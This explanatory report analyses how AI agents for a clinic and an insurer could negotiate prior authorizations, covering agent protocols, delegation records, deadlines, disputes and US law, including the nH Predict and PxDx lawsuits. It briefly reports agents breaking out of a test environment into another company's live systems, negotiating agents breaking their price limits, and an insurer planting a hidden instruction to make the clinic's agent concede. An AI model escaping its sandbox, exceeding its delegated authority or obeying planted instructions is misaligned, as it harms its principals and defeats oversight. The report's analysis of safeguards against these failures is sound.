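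To study bargaining over contract prices, researchers could give each agent a secret limit, called a reservation value. If Elm Street would accept $500 for an MRI and Northfield would pay up to $700, the surplus is $200. Researchers could then measure how often the agents agreed, how they divided the $200, and how often either one revealed or broke its limit. Swapping the models between the two sides would show whether an advantage came from the model or from the role.

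The agents should also deal with each other many times. Most of these experiments involve one-off deals between strangers, while Northfield and Elm Street would negotiate for years. An agent with a good memory could work out the other side's limit from its past concessions, even if nobody revealed it.

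## What a protocol between opposed AI agents has to specify

Researchers wrote the rules for the bargaining experiments. If Elm Street and Northfield let their agents deal with each other, they would have to build on the protocols available in late 2026. Technology companies designed most of these protocols to help agents cooperate, so the protocols cover how agents connect and exchange work. They offer much less to two parties who each expect the other to take advantage of them.

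### The protocols in use

| Protocol | What it connects | Who governs it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An agent and its tools or data | Its maintainers, within the Agentic AI Foundation | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | One agent and another | The Agentic AI Foundation | What a skill means, how far an approval extends, payment |
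| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | A shopping agent, a merchant and payment companies | Working groups of the FIDO Alliance | How the sides agree on a price, delegation between agents, dispute procedures |

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, the inputs each one needs and the form of its output. Elm Street's agent could use MCP to search Dana Reyes's chart, with an access token that covers only her records. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes an update that lets a server start a slow job and give the agent a reference number for checking on it later.

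Google launched A2A in April 2025. More than 150 organisations backed it by the time it moved to the same foundation in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills and how to reach it. When another agent sends it a message, it can open a task, and the task's status shows whether the work is under way, complete or rejected. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to hand jobs to the agents inside other companies' apps, and all of these agents are trying to help the same user.

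AP2 is closer to what opposed parties need, because its designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. Suppose Reyes wants an agent to buy a back brace for at most $60. She signs an "open mandate" with her limits. When the agent finds a brace for $48, the merchant signs the exact order and the agent signs a "closed mandate" for it. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and return signed receipts. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software to make these checks, even for a company that otherwise uses a language model.

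Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which turns the user's authorization into evidence that a bank can check for itself. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, competing protocols will represent consent differently.

### Identity and authority

Northfield needs to know that the agent asking about Reyes acts for Elm Street. A2A lets an agent sign its card, so a recipient can tell whether anyone has altered it. But *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer deserves trust. An impostor could copy Northfield's card, change only the web address, sign the copy with a different key and collect patients' records.

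AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a partial solution. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, issues a signed badge that links an agent to the organisation that published it. The recipient must still decide whether to trust the badge's issuer, and A2A has no standard registry to consult. Healthcare has a registry, but a personal trainer obtained at least 20 provider numbers from it, so a registry for agents would need to check licences as well as names.

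Northfield needs to know what an agent may do as well as whose agent it is. A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization, but it doesn't define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY's tools can limit which software an agent may use, but they can't yet tie that permission to one task. As an example of the danger of broad permissions, AGNTCY cites an OpenAI test in which agents told to solve a security benchmark broke out of their test environment and reached another company's live systems.

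A delegation record would fill this gap. It is a signed statement of what an agent may disclose, decide and agree to for its principal. Elm Street's might look like this:

| Question | Elm Street's answer |
|---|---|
| What may the agent disclose? | Reyes's notes about back pain from this year |
| What may it decide? | Whether to accept fewer therapy visits for now |
| What may it agree to? | Up to 18 visits in total, at the contract price |
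| When must it ask a person? | Before giving up any of the 18 visits for good |
| When does its authority end? | After 60 days, or earlier if Elm Street cancels it |

Northfield's agent needs one too, or Northfield could later say the agent had no authority to approve anything. The March 2026 attachments rule adopted a guide to signatures and delegation but doesn't require insurers to sign their decisions.

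Each side also has to keep part of the record private from the other. If Elm Street's doctor thinks 14 visits would probably be enough, Northfield mustn't find out. AP2 handles a similar problem by sending the shopper's budget to the payment companies, not the merchant, although AP2 allows one company to be both. Elm Street could keep its private limit on its own computers, where ordinary software would check each acceptance against it before signing. Northfield would see only that the agent had authority to accept.

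AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate for another purchase unless the seller has rejected the first purchase. Elm Street's record needs a similar rule, so that an agent can't use its authority for 18 visits twice, for a total of 36.

### Terms and criteria

Both agents have to mean the same thing by "18 sessions". Physical therapists bill many services in 15-minute units, so an agent could read the phrase as 18 visits or as four and a half hours of treatment. A2A doesn't prevent this ambiguity, because it describes skills only by names, tags and examples. A request also has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text.

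AGNTCY suggests adding such a field, provided it can only narrow what the sender was already allowed to do. Otherwise an agent could gain authority just by claiming it. Healthcare would need to add its own vocabulary, including a single code for partial approval, which insurers have reported as either a modification or a denial.

The agents also need to know the rule they are arguing about, but none of these protocols requires a party to publish its criteria. Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted insurers to publish their medical policies in a form software can read, along with the procedure for escalating a case. One obstacle is that other companies own some of the criteria, and HL7 already lets insurers use adaptive forms to conceal them.

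If the insurer publishes its criteria, a clinic's AI can more easily write notes that satisfy them. That is a reason for the insurer to ask for evidence from outside the clinic's software, but not to hide the criteria. A clinic that can't see the criteria will send more requests that fail them, and can't tell whether the insurer followed them.

Each request should also name the version of the rule it relies on and include a hash of the rule's text, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. AP2 uses a hash to tie a mandate to one exact order. Here, Northfield could not tighten the rule after receiving the request and claim that it had always read that way.

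### Deadlines, refusals and rounds

A2A timestamps each status update, but its tasks have no field for when a decision is due. AP2 mandates can expire, which ends an agent's authority but doesn't require anyone to respond. HIPAA also set no deadline for answering authorization requests until the 2024 rule gave many insurers seven days to answer ordinary ones.

The protocol also needs a rule for how questions affect a deadline. If every question restarts the clock, Northfield can ask one on the sixth day and gain another week. Pausing the clock while Northfield waits for Elm Street to answer would be better. The protocol would also have to specify what happens if Northfield misses the deadline. Sending the case to an outside reviewer at Northfield's expense would be safer than automatic approval, which would reward clinics for flooding a slow insurer with bad requests.

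A2A has a "rejected" status and AP2's rejection receipts include an error message, but neither has codes for why a treatment fails a medical rule. Even where codes exist, as in remittance advices, an insurer can choose a vague one. A useful refusal would include the part of the rule that the request failed, a quotation of the evidence, and what would change the decision. PHTI's participants similarly wanted structured next steps instead of just a yes or no.

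None of the protocols limits the number of rounds or charges for them. In the earlier example, one more question gained Northfield $7.50 on average because Elm Street sometimes dropped the scan, but answering it cost Elm Street $12.50. If Northfield had to pay for the answer, it would lose $5 on average and wouldn't ask. It would still ask a question that was worth $60 because it often exposed a mistaken request.

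An obstructive question worth $60 would too, so the protocol also needs a cap, perhaps two rounds of questions. If cases that reach the cap are refused, Northfield can waste both rounds, and if they are approved, Elm Street can hold back its evidence. Sending these cases to a person avoids both problems, as long as the side that caused the delay pays. Arbitration under the No Surprises Act shows the risk of cheap escalation.

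### Records, disputes and people

AP2's signed receipts let each side prove what the other accepted. A2A supports signed agent cards, but its standard messages have no signature field. According to Ghumare, A2A's software kits store tasks in temporary memory by default, so a restart can erase them.

Opposed parties should each keep a full copy of the exchange, signed by both. If each message included a hash of the previous one, neither side could remove a message without breaking the chain of hashes. Elm Street could then prove that Northfield received the therapist's notes on Monday, but not that anyone had read them.

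AP2 leaves out a procedure for disputes, which some developers are trying to supply. *ADRP* (2026) is an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. It distinguishes between disputes that software can settle using signed records, such as whether an agent exceeded its spending limit, and those that need judgment, such as whether the work was good enough. Before the agent starts work, its principal signs an agreement that sets the pool of arbitrators, the fees and the governing law.

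This separation would work well for Elm Street and Northfield. Software could tell that the clinic had billed for 13 visits with approval for only 12, while a doctor would have to judge whether a 13th was necessary. But the proposal relies on a list of arbitrators that one organisation, SwarmSync, publishes. In medical payment disputes, the most generous arbitration firms received the most cases, so opposed parties shouldn't let one side, or a company that depends on that side's business, control the list.

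A separate IETF draft, *Agent Contestability Bindings* (2026), would attach a forum for complaints to each authorization, so that neither side could switch to a more favorable forum later. It would also record whether one party or several chose the forum, but it can't prove that the forum is independent.

Under A2A, when an agent pauses for authorization, the request goes back to the agent that gave it the task and, if necessary, up a chain to a human. If Northfield's agent pauses while handling Elm Street's request, that human works for Elm Street. The clinic also needs a way to reach a doctor at Northfield. This shouldn't depend on an agent noticing when to ask, since the provider's agent in *χ-Bench* never requested a phone call between the doctors when a case called for one. A refusal on medical grounds could include an appointment for the call.

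### Tests and new versions

A2A comes with a tool that inspects an agent's messages and a kit that tests whether different implementations work together. Healthcare's experience suggests that opponents also need to test the content of the answers. Drummond Group's *FHIRplace Program Report Q2 2026* (2026) describes ten weeks of tests between systems acting as insurers and providers. The systems used CRD, the FHIR guide for finding out whether a treatment needs approval.

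| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid reply with the wrong coverage decision | 106 |
| Reply with no coverage decision | 83 |
| Faults in the structure of the data | 53 |
| Technical or transport faults | 46 |
| Other | 48 |
| Total | 336 |

More than half of the problems were therefore wrong or missing decisions. The participants were software companies working through test cases, and some may not have loaded the right rules, so the figures don't measure how often real insurers get decisions wrong. But the results show that a system can send a valid message with the wrong answer. Test cases for opposed agents should therefore include requests with known correct decisions, and some of those requests should stay secret so that nobody can prepare for them.

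A test also can't show whether anyone uses a working system. CMS has proposed that insurers report how much traffic their interfaces receive. These reports could reveal interfaces that pass every test but that providers avoid.

Protocols have to change, but not so often that the two sides can't keep up. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, broke software written to read the previous version. Compatibility modes eased the transition, but the JavaScript kit for the new version came out four months later. MCP's maintainers now promise at least 12 months' notice before they remove a feature. AP2 puts a version number in each type of mandate, and the recipient has to match it exactly.

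Healthcare has had the opposite problem, because its standards have changed too slowly. The same version of the X12 formats has been compulsory since 2012. FHIR may change faster, since ONC proposed to let older versions of several guides expire by January 1, 2028. Opposed parties also need an expiry date. Without one, Northfield could keep using an old version to avoid giving specific reasons for refusal. An agreement should also keep the meaning it had under the version the parties used when they signed it.

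### Twelve visits now, six later

PHTI gives the example of a request for 18 therapy sessions where the guideline supports 12. To see how these parts would work together in such a case, suppose the doctor wants Reyes to have 18 more visits after the MRI. Northfield's published rule allows 12 with a therapist's written plan, and another six if the patient's score on a 100-point disability scale has fallen by at least 10 points after the eighth visit.

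| Message | Main content | How the sender could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinic requests | 18 visits of 45 minutes; diagnosis, starting score of 46 and therapist's plan; version of the rule; proof of authority | Exaggerate the starting score so that later progress looks greater |
| 2. Insurer offers | 12 visits now; 6 undecided until it sees the score after visit 8 | Apply a stricter rule than the published one |
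| 3. Clinic accepts | 12 visits; request for the other 6 stays open | Plan to bill for longer visits than Reyes receives |
| 4. Insurer confirms | Certification number, expiry date and a seven-day limit for the next decision | Approve now and find a reason to refuse the claim later |
| 5. Clinic sends evidence | Score has fallen from 46 to 33 | Invent the new score |
| 6. Insurer decides | 6 more visits, with the part of the rule that allows them | Ask a needless question and interrupt treatment |

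The third message, "accept in part", needs its own code. With only "accept" and "reject", Elm Street might give up six visits by accepting 12, or delay all the treatment by refusing. Accepting in part lets Reyes start treatment while the disagreement continues.

The rule asks for the score after the eighth visit, when Reyes, at two visits a week, has two weeks of approved treatment left. Northfield can take its full seven days and still leave a week for a question and a reply. If the rule had asked for the score after the tenth visit, only one week would remain, and a single question could interrupt her therapy.

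Because the rule is published, both sides' software can work out that it allows 12 visits for now. Elm Street therefore gains nothing from the common bargaining tactic of asking for 30 in the hope of getting 18. Software can also check that Northfield cited the right version of the rule and that Elm Street didn't bill for a 13th visit too early.

No message format can show that Reyes's score fell by 13 points. She could fill in the questionnaire on her phone each time and send the same signed copy to both sides. She isn't neutral either, because she may want more therapy, but the clinic couldn't change her answers. For claims that nobody can check this way, the penalty for lying has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of exposure.

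### Could language models make formats unnecessary?

Because language models can read almost any document, spending years agreeing on formats may seem pointless. In *MCP in EHRs* (Mandel, 2025), Josh Mandel, a physician and software engineer who works on FHIR at Microsoft, expects standards to become much less important in the long term, because a language model could translate a records company's data if the company explained it well enough.

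Some evidence supports this view. Orion Health, which sells healthcare software, describes a demonstration at an HL7 event in which agents arranged a cardiology referral. When one agent couldn't read a structured message, the two agreed on another format and completed the referral. Supporters call this approach "conversational interoperability". The agents use ordinary language to discuss what they need, then usually exchange the data through existing standards such as FHIR.

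This flexibility would be useful for unusual cases, where writing a standard takes more work than it saves. But both agents in the demonstration wanted the referral to succeed. An insurer that wanted to delay could keep claiming it couldn't read a message and asking for another format. Agents should therefore be free to agree on another format, but neither should be allowed to refuse the standard one.

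Mandel also found that one company's full export of patient data had thousands of tables, with too little documentation for even an expert to understand them. Models have become much better since that conversation in May 2025, but a better model still has to guess what a column means if nobody has written it down.

The stronger reason to keep formats is that both sides must read a commitment the same way. Suppose Northfield's agent writes, "We can support 12 visits now and would look favorably on six more." Elm Street's model might read that as approval for 18 visits, and Northfield's as approval for 12. Both readings are reasonable, and a smarter model couldn't prove either one right. If opposing agents read one in 1,000 of the 272 million yearly authorization requests differently, they would have 272,000 disputes a year.

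Auditors need fixed fields too. To find out how often Northfield approves fewer visits than doctors request, a regulator has to count partial approvals the same way at every insurer. A language model could classify free-text letters, but its errors might vary with the wording of the letter or the model used. Insurers could also learn to write refusals that the model would count as approvals.

The number of visits, the decision, the deadline and the acceptance should be in coded fields. The doctor's argument, the therapist's notes and the insurer's explanation can stay in ordinary language, where models are most useful, but the protocol should specify that the coded fields prevail if the text disagrees with them. Albayaydh and Zhao similarly restrict each negotiation message to a small set of types, such as an offer, an acceptance or a rejection.

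### One engine instead of two agents

The two sides could also replace both agents with one shared engine, a real-time approval system like the one Optum is building. In Reyes's case, it would immediately show the doctor that Northfield covers 12 visits and what evidence would support six more. This would avoid repeated rounds between agents and the risk that one leaks its side's private limits.

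Someone would first have to reconcile the insurers' different medical policies. PHTI expects the biggest savings to come from spotting difficult requests early, and an engine could at least send those straight to a doctor.

Control of the engine would be a serious problem. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth, so a hospital that used its engine would be relying on an insurer's parent company. The owner would also see both sides' data, as Change Healthcare did, and an outage could stop everyone at once.

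A shared engine also removes the check that a clinic's own agent would provide. Suppose the engine wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 requests. A clinic with its own agent might notice and contest 160 of those errors, while a clinic that relies on the shared engine would get the same wrong answers and might contest none. Regular independent reviews could find some of the errors, but the clinic would still need the right to disagree.

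A better design might be for Northfield to publish its rule as a small program and for each side to run its own copy on the same coded facts. If the results differed, the two sides would have used different facts or different versions of the program, and the signed log would show which. The Da Vinci Project dropped a similar idea partly because insurers would have had to hand over their rules. This design also can't settle questions such as whether earlier therapy was "adequate", so agents or doctors would still have to argue about those.

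For some services, the cheapest protocol might be no review. PHTI's participants suggested that providers could accept a lower price in return for skipping authorization. In the earlier example, the paperwork for a typical case before AI cost Elm Street $30 and Northfield $54. Elm Street would therefore break even if it accepted $590 for a $620 scan without review. Northfield would save $54 on paperwork and $30 on the price, so it would save money overall unless review had been preventing more than about 14% of scans. This assumes doctors wouldn't order more scans without review, which Northfield would have good reason to doubt.

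## Who answers in law for what an agent decides or agrees

US law restricts software that refuses medical care much more than software that makes contracts. Medicare and several states require a clinician to review medical refusals, so Northfield's agent might be allowed to approve Dana Reyes's MRI but not to refuse it. Contract law has recognised agreements between two computers since 1999, even when nobody read the terms.

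### Who may refuse care

| Source | Who must follow it | Rule on medical refusals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations and 2024 guidance | Private insurers that offer Medicare coverage | A clinician reviews the refusal, and a prediction alone can't justify it | In force |
| Medicaid managed care regulation | Insurers that run Medicaid plans | An "individual" with suitable expertise decides; no mention of software | In force |
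| California's SB 1120 | Insurers that the state regulates | Only a licensed clinician may refuse care as unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| Laws in other states | Insurers that those states regulate | Most require a person to review refusals | Enacted; details vary |

The Medicare guidance lets insurers use algorithms to help with decisions. But insurers must base a refusal on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Insurers also can't let AI change the coverage criteria over time or apply internal criteria that the public can't see.

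California forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. By December 2025, seven states had laws on automated authorization, and six of them required a person to review every refusal. The opinion article *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations* (Insurance Thought Leadership) cites a KFF count of nine states by April 2026. None of these laws protects workers in employers' self-funded plans, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans.

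Medicaid's rule is less clear. The word "individual" implies a human, but the regulation doesn't expressly stop software from issuing a refusal. No equivalent rule applies where a state runs Medicaid itself. In June 2026 MACPAC advised CMS to require a qualified person to authorize every medical refusal and partial approval in both settings. It also wanted states to make insurers disclose how they use automation. CMS doesn't have to follow this advice.

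The Trump administration, however, issued a 2025 executive order telling the Attorney General and the Commerce Secretary to act against "onerous" state AI rules, and it has asked Congress to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed an override. Even a general federal AI law might leave state rules on insurers' use of AI in place, because a 1945 statute protects state insurance laws from federal laws that don't specifically concern insurance.

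Requiring a clinician for medical refusals also leaves two gaps. One state told MACPAC that its software automatically refuses requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information. If Northfield's software can't find the therapist's notes, it could refuse Reyes's scan as "incomplete" without a clinician seeing the request. The second gap is delay. When Elm Street asks for 18 therapy visits, Northfield's agent could approve 12 and leave six undecided. Regulators would have to say whether that counts as a partial refusal. Otherwise, an agent could avoid human review by leaving visits undecided.

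### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others filed a class action in November 2023, which Potter (2026), a longtime critic of the health insurance industry, describes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

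The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth replies that the claim rests on a "faulty premise", because nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

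The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

A Senate investigation found that one insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as it automated more of its reviews. This doesn't prove that automation caused the rise, and when MACPAC reported, no study had compared refusal rates with and without automation. Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. That pressure would leave reviewers little freedom to disagree with the software.

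The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, not on any AI law. The documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the judge let the patients sue over whether the company had kept that promise. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), one measure of the harm is how much patients overpaid for insurance that was supposed to include this review. This theory could cover patients who never appealed. But it also gives insurers a reason to remove such promises, so it is a poor substitute for a law that requires human review.

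*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. The company must also produce records from its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code, data or rules.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask to represent a class and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may have slipped, because the court, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

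### The PxDx lawsuit

Cigna's much simpler PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna's policy accepts for the procedure. If not, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign the refusal. Citing internal documents, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

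In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up approvals, that its doctors consider the codes and the relevant policy, and that patients can appeal. Cigna has a point about simple mismatches, because a doctor doesn't need a patient's whole chart to see that a code isn't on a list. But the chart might show an accepted diagnosis that the clinic forgot to put on the claim.

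The judge dismissed the main claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna says the judge did so because the patients could identify nothing in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. Two other claims survived, one for breach of the duty to act in members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to let the plaintiffs file for class certification on October 29, with the last brief due in March 2027. A parallel suit is under way in Connecticut.

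Whether a law covers a system like PxDx may also depend on how the law defines AI. California, Illinois and Texas include fixed rules in their definitions of automation, while Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. A system that matches codes against a list might fall outside the laws in the last three states, even though it could refuse care as quickly as a language model.

### Whether human review means anything

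Refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes only 100 hours of doctors' time. Rucker and colleagues reported that one Cigna doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. Spending ten minutes on each of those claims would have taken 10,000 hours.

The volume of requests is a weaker reason to skip a doctor's review than it seems, because software can approve the easy cases. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. If a doctor reviewed each of these for ten minutes, the whole industry would need about 333 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. It would need fewer than 700 even if doctors also reviewed an equal number of requests that they ended up approving. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25, less than the $40–50 an insurer already spends on a round of authorization.

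Giving doctors enough time to review a case doesn't guarantee that they decide independently. MACPAC warns that the way software presents a case can bias the reviewer towards agreeing with the software. If Northfield's software recommends 1,000 refusals and its doctors overrule only five, either the software is very accurate or the doctors are approving whatever it suggests. An auditor could find out by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the doctors catch. A legal requirement for human review should include a test like this.

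### Paying reviewers from the savings

Medicare's six-state trial of prior authorization, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), raises another problem. Technology companies review requests for a few services, such as implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A licensed clinician must make any refusal, but the company earns a share of the spending its reviews prevent. CMS adjusts this share for the company's performance.

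If, for example, the share is 10% and the treatment costs $5,000, a refusal that stands could earn the company $500, while an approval earns it nothing. The clinician may be careful and honest, but works for an employer that profits from refusals. Performance measures could offset this incentive if they penalise wrong refusals heavily enough. A flat fee per review would be safer, with deductions for both wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

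PHTI called WISeR "a closely watched test case" in April 2026. No evaluation of its effects on patients seems to have appeared yet. A fall in spending would not by itself show success, because wrong refusals also reduce spending.

### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

Agreements follow different rules. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, and a federal law from 2000 has a similar rule.

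UETA treats the program as a tool, so the person or company using it is responsible for what it does. Its drafters expected that AI might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left the courts to adapt the definition. UETA also requires that both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and whoever wants to enforce the contract must show that the program acted for the other side. A signed delegation record would help prove this.

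In ordinary agency law, an agent has to be a person, so software doesn't qualify. Courts could still borrow the idea of apparent authority. If a hospital gives its purchasing manager the usual title and powers, a supplier can generally rely on the manager's signature, even if the hospital had privately set a lower spending limit. If the hospital presents an AI agent as able to make deals, a court could likewise hold the hospital to a deal that exceeds the agent's private limit.

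Companies have had little success in denying responsibility for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### An agent that concedes too much

Suppose Elm Street tells its agent to accept no less than $500 for an MRI, but the agent agrees to $450 for the next 1,000 scans. The clinic would receive $50,000 less than its minimum for those scans. Whether it can get out of the agreement depends mostly on what Northfield knew. US courts have decided few cases about language models that negotiate, so these are likely outcomes under general legal principles.

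| What happened | Is Elm Street likely to owe the scans at the agreed price? |
|---|---|
| Northfield didn't know about the $500 limit | Yes |
| Elm Street's delegation record had told Northfield about the limit | No, because Northfield couldn't reasonably rely on the agent's consent |
| The agent wrote $45, and Northfield could see it was a slip | Probably not, because of the law of mistake |
| Northfield hid an instruction that made the agent lower its price | Probably not, because Northfield caused the error |
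| The two sides had agreed to confirm unusually low prices, but Northfield skipped this step | Probably not, if the check would have caught the error |

The last row applies a UETA rule on security procedures. UETA also lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. Reyes might use this protection after mistyping a number into an insurer's system, but it wouldn't help when two companies' agents deal with each other.

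Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed them, arguing that they were a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software and upheld the deals, because the programmer had not been trying to exploit such an error. This test is harder to apply to a language model, which works out its tactics during the negotiation. A court might instead have to ask what the company knew about its model's behavior, or whether the model's messages showed that it had detected the mistake.

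Elm Street would have to reveal its $500 limit to have a good chance of getting out of a deal at $450, and Northfield would then probably offer exactly $500. Since the agents in Liu's tests sometimes broke their limits, a software check on each acceptance would protect the clinic better than the courts would.

The law may also hold insurers to their agents' approvals. California, for example, bars insurers from withdrawing an authorization after the provider has relied on it in good faith and given the care. Northfield could therefore have to pay the full price of a treatment its agent wrongly approved, whereas a wrong refusal may cost it nothing unless somebody appeals. An agent tuned only to avoid losses for the insurer would refuse too often.

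### Official standards for agents

In February 2026 NIST, the federal standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-developed standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also sought comments on how organisations could identify agents and control what each one may do. Its standards are normally voluntary and can't settle whether a contract is binding, but a court could use them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

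Insurance regulators are working on narrower problems. Their national association has written a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which 25 states have adopted. It is also testing a tool to help regulators find weaknesses in insurers' systems. The tool could be useful because, according to MACPAC, some states would notice automation only if it visibly changed an insurer's results.

### Format, disclosure or liability

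A legislature could require opposed agents to use a common format, make their principals disclose how the agents work, or hold the principals liable for harm the agents cause.

A compulsory format is the easiest of these requirements to check, and it makes the others easier to check too. If all insurers use the same codes for refusals, a regulator can compare them without reading millions of letters. Software companies also avoid building a separate system for each state, which companies and insurers complained about to MACPAC. But Northfield could still wrongly refuse a request and report the refusal with the correct code.

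Disclosure is the best way to find problems that neither patients nor doctors can see from outside. Nobody who received a Cigna refusal could have known how many seconds Cigna's doctor had spent on it. Insurers could report review times and how often their reviewers overrule the software, without publishing source code. Those figures would probably have prompted questions about Cigna's PxDx system long before the internal documents leaked. But disclosure does little if nobody has the power or motive to act on it.

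The advantage of liability is that lawmakers don't need to predict how agents will work. Northfield could choose between better software, more doctors and fewer authorization rules, as long as it paid for its mistakes. But the payments have to be large enough to make preventing mistakes worthwhile. Suppose a doctor who spent ten minutes reading each case would find that 10% of Northfield's planned refusals of a $620 scan are wrong. Reading would cost Northfield an average of $87 per case: $25 for the doctor's time and $62 for scans it would otherwise have refused. If patients contest only 12% of the wrong refusals, Northfield would have to pay more than $7,250 for each contested one before reading saved it money. If a class action were sure to cover every wrong refusal, the threshold would fall to $870.

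That is why class certification matters so much in the nH Predict and PxDx cases. But lawsuits are slow. The nH Predict plaintiffs waited more than two years for the order that gave them many of the documents they needed. Liability is probably the best starting point, since contract law already holds companies responsible for most of what their software agrees to. For refusals, liability works only with disclosure, because a patient can't sue over a careless review without knowing it was careless.
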